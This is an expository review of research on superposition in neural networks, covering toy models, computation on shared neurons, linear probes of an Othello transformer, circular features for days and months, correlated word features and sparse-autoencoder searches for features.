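The large networks arranged their features in many small shapes, splitting the 30 dimensions into orthogonal subspaces, one for each shape. A feature therefore interferes only with the few others in its own shape. Within a shape, the directions are far from orthogonal. Paired features have a cosine of −1, the largest overlap possible, and some features in a pentagon have a cosine of −0.81. When only one feature is active, these large overlaps do no harm because they are negative and the ReLU removes the interference. When several are active, recovering them can fail completely. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a triangle, all active at equal strength. Their directions cancel exactly, so h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, and no decoder can tell the two inputs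 apart.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also reports opposite pairs, in a toy network where two pairs of features have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations learned a single direction for each pair. That direction lay almost exactly along the same line as both features, but the autoencoder's unit responded to only one of them.

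The shapes can change as abruptly as the two-feature solution does. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon with every feature at a density of 0.05, then made one feature sparser, and the other four moved toward it. When that feature was about 2.5 times as sparse as the rest, it disappeared and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in the worse of two shapes, so the team ran it several times and kept the network with the lowest loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) partly explains this by showing that regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope for training to follow.

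Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. It also seems to depend on the model's scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. At small widths, the features split into a stored group and an ignored group, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. As the width grew, the stored group expanded continuously until it included every feature. A theory that treats the overlaps between features as nearly random predicted the losses well. On this account, neat polytopes form in networks with few dimensions and few active features, while large networks use almost-orthogonal directions.

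Interference also makes a network easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are small input changes chosen to do the most damage. The toy networks' vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition set in. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), toy networks that were easy to attack had about twice as much interference as robust ones.

### Computing with shared neurons

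The networks so far only store features and read them back. Their hidden layer has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues first added neurons by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature at densities above about 0.5. At densities below 0.04, each feature used two neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But a hidden ReLU only hinders copying. If the hidden layer had a bias, the network would use it to make every neuron positive, and the ReLU would have no effect.

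The team therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU. Inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features without sharing neurons between them, but it had 100 features, each 80% as important as the one before.

With dense features, each neuron responded to only one feature. As the density fell, neurons became polysemantic, and the network approximated absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate densities, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it responded to only one feature.

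Elhage and colleagues traced how some of the sharing works. One neuron might read two features with weights 2 and −½ and write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If only the second is active, at −1, the activation is ½. The neuron correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds ¼ to the first. The interference is therefore mostly from the first feature to the second output. A second neuron can strongly inhibit that output whenever the first feature is positive, which makes the output's total negative, and its ReLU turns the total into zero.

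This is a real computation on shared neurons, but the experiment cannot show how much the network gains from it. Changing the density changes the task, so losses at different densities can't be compared.

Later attempts to measure the gain have had mixed results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's advantage to a flaw in the setup, which mixed other inputs into the correct answers. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes the ReLU of 50 features and ignores the rest.

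In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Under the fourth power, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of ½, so ignoring features is heavily penalized. The new network handled all 100 features. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features, though the outputs rose only about 81% as steeply as they should have. Under squared error, the same network handled only half the features. Sparsity alone was therefore not enough to produce computation in superposition on this task.

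### Replications

Before publication, Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and several reproduced results with their own code. McGrath repeated the basic experiments and the phase maps. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clusters of dimensionality, and the sudden jumps in dimensionality during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn replicated other parts, and Marius Hobbhahn replicated the results for networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. These replications make a coding error an unlikely explanation for the results, but they all used the same kind of synthetic data as the original experiments.

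In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) replicated several results, then gave the model enough neurons that features did not have to share them. Training could still end in either a monosemantic or a polysemantic solution, depending on the path it took. Changing the initialization and training method made the networks monosemantic.

Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had reproduced the basic plots, the phase maps and the plot of dimensions per feature. The Redwood team found that the phase map looks quite different with other activation functions, some of which produce more polysemantic neurons. Scherlis and colleagues used a toy model that adds up the squares of its features, which let them solve exactly for the best allocation of dimensions. In that model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis,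 a measure of how much a quantity's variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. A feature whose values are spread evenly around zero when active meets this condition if it is active less than 60% of the time.

As in the original network, the most important features each got their own dimension, the least important got none, and those in between shared dimensions. But the fraction of a dimension each feature got rose smoothly with its importance instead of staying near 1/2, and all the features that shared dimensions formed one large block instead of many small shapes. Every neuron in such a block mixes many features, whereas with small blocks one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few.

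## What the toy models assumed, and the evidence from trained networks

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as their toy networks did. They thought the link with adversarial examples might also carry over, but were much less certain that the geometry and the course of training would. Their main evidence was that the toy networks reproduced what researchers had already seen in real neurons. For example, many neurons in language models seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations and several at weaker ones, and neurons in the absolute-value toy network showed the same pattern.

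That match is indirect evidence, because the toy networks also had properties nobody had established for real ones. Their activations were a linear function of the features, each feature was a single number, most features occurred independently, and the team knew the full list of features.

### Linear by construction

In the basic toy network, the activation vector is h = Wx, which is a sum of directions whatever values training gives W. The experiments could therefore show how a network arranges directions, but not that networks prefer directions to other ways of representing features. Evidence for that preference has to come from networks whose design doesn't force them to use directions. The best-known test uses Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs.

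In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or any indication that a board exists. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the network's activation vectors. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer classified each tile as black, white or empty with up to 98.7% accuracy. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, never exceeded 75%. When the team edited the activations so that the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The network seemed to store the board and use it to predict moves, but it did not seem to represent the board as directions.

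Olah argued that the network might still represent the board linearly, through features other than those the probes had tested for. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, independently had the same idea and found such features. The network, which predicts moves for both sides, records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%.

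This explains why the earlier linear probe failed. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The linear probe could still recognize empty tiles. On average over a game, slightly more than half the tiles are occupied, so recognizing the empty ones and guessing the disc colors on the rest would give about 73% accuracy, close to the probe's score.

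Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these directions by adding multiples of them to its activations. They flipped a disc this way in 1,000 test positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 to 0.10, about as low as with Li's more elaborate method. But the board doesn't fully explain the predictions, because late in the game the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board.

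The prediction came before the evidence, which counters the possible objection that Olah and Nanda rescued the hypothesis by changing the features after it had failed a test. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Nanda described the prediction as informally pre-registered, contrary to the evidence at the time, and at "genuine risk of falsification".

The prediction was loose, since by Nanda's account Olah said only that the network might use a different set of features. The result is persuasive mainly because the features are simple. The rules treat both players alike, so a network can compute the legal moves from which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent, without representing their colors. If the only linear description had needed a separate feature for every arrangement of discs, the hypothesis would have held only trivially. *Linear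 Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that a linear probe can read the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", even in a transformer with a single layer. Still, these are small networks trained on an artificial task, and a language model might represent some things differently.

### One number per feature

Each toy feature had a single strength, so one direction was enough to represent it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features in language models that seem to need two dimensions. In GPT-2-small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each lie in order around a circle. The days and months also form circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

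Engels and colleagues treat a circle as one feature, even though it has two coordinates. They count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Location is reducible if latitude and longitude are independent, and dog breed is reducible because a dog of one breed is not also of another. On a circle, the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are not independent. They also occur together, since both are usually nonzero.

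The team found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so the team grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity and examined what each group represented.

Circles are convenient for arithmetic that wraps around. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B such problems about days and months, and found that both models use the circles to solve them. When the researchers moved a model's activations along the circle, its answer changed predictably.

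The weekday circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it is compatible with the claim Olah considered deeper, that features add up and scale with their strength. Suppose the day at angle θ contributes cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another. A network can add this to the contributions of other features, and doubling both coordinates doubles the feature's strength without changing the day. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense. They propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation vector is a sum of many features that may each have a few dimensions and that occupy almost-orthogonal subspaces.

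"Toy Models of Superposition" refers readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, but Olah admitted in Anthropic's July 2024 update that the team had never published it. The update partly fills the gap by explaining that each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, with its angle giving the meaning and its length the strength. Someone who probes for "Tuesday" is therefore still looking for a direction, and the Othello result still supports the claim that features combine by addition.

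But a circle contains infinitely many rays, and it is unclear whether to count them as one feature or many. Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason to count them as one, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report evidence that the circular representations encode time continuously.

### Features that occur together

In most of the toy experiments, features were active independently of one another. Real data are different, since a picture that contains fur probably also contains ears. Elhage and colleagues tried a few small cases in which features were always active together, though with independent strengths. The networks gave such features orthogonal directions if there was room. With less room, the networks placed the features side by side, and with less still, they stored only the sum and lost the difference.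 Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which cause errors only when both features are active.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took their feature correlations from real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia collection. Each word was one feature, equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. They then trained the ReLU network from the 2022 paper to compress and reconstruct these lists of 1s and 0s.

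Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network stores them in one dimension with weights of 1/√2 each. It reconstructs each word as half that word's value plus half the other's. For independent features, this is McGrath's "confused" solution. Here, because the words always appear together, the reconstruction is exactly right, even though half of it is interference. Real words are less closely tied, but "December" can still help reconstruct "Christmas", and the ReLU removes some of the remaining errors.

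In a network with 200 dimensions, words of the same kind, such as verbs, proper names or sports, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies entirely on correlations, they add up to only 200. The average squared length is then 0.02 per word, so the 2022 team's method of counting stored features by the length of their directions would miss most of them.

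The months also formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. The team got the same circle by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, directly to the word lists. A circle can therefore come from how often words occur together, even if each month is a separate on-or-off feature. This makes the shape alone weaker evidence that a language model has a two-dimensional feature. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are better evidence because they show that the models use the circle in their computations.

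The study also supports the doubts expressed in "Toy Models of Superposition" about the geometry it found. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, a ReLU network arranged the features in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. The shapes therefore depend on the data and the number of dimensions, and "almost orthogonal" poorly describes related features that point in similar directions.

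### Superposition among tokens

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to measure how many of them share dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated tokens as the features instead. A language model's final matrix has one row per token in its vocabulary, and they measured how much these rows overlap in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

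The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew. In the team's toy network, the loss also fell as 1/m when the network stored all its features, because most of the loss came from squared overlaps. The language models' loss fell at a similar rate, as 1/m^0.91, after the team subtracted a constant for the part that does not depend on size. The team concluded that language models are in strong superposition and that this helps explain why larger models make better predictions.

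As with the embeddings that Guha studied, the weak overlap is no evidence that training arranged the directions, because random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. The link with loss is also uncertain, because wider models are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues had no separate measure of how much the extra depth contributes. Above all, tokens are the model's inputs and outputs, and they don't include the features that interpretability researchers most want to find, such as a representation of deception.

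### Searching for the unknown features

Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of every feature in a model for safety reasons. They hoped to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Searching for known problems can't rule out unknown ones, but researchers with a full list could check every feature. They couldn't expect to find no deception feature, since a model that understands the world has to represent deception. A more realistic claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. In a model with superposition, researchers can't get the list of features by listing neurons, so they first have to find the directions that represent features.

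Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They forced very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even without superposition.

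The team therefore left the language model unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to look for its features. For an activation vector x, each unit i of the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of x, adds a constant and applies a ReLU to get a strength fᵢ. The autoencoder then rebuilds x as b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is unit i's direction and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that this method recovered invented features almost perfectly, but that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

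Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of directions, or features. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron represented. Some features responded to Arabic script, Hebrew or DNA sequences, and the team found no matching neurons for these. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer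 provides.

This was much better than reading neurons, but it did not produce a definite list of features. With 512 directions, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. With 4,096, three did, including one for base64 that encodes readable text, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that smaller dictionaries summarize an ideal set of features that a large enough dictionary would reveal.

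It could be impossible to find every feature in a large model. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah noted that an autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but that the company's model, Claude, also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that there were at least a hundred times as many features still to find, and thought that the rarest might be impossible to recover. If they are, a safety argument that depends on checking every feature would fail.

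It is also uncertain whether the recovered directions reflect the model's own structure. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and found closely matching features, with a correlation of 0.91 for Arabic script. They also trained an autoencoder on the first transformer after shuffling its weights. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the richer features depend on what the transformer learned, but the team took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

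Shi and colleagues note that researchers usually judge a recovered feature by how well a verbal description predicts when it is active, or by how the output changes when they edit the activations along its direction. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several such evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features, though this result does not show that ordinary autoencoders miss them.
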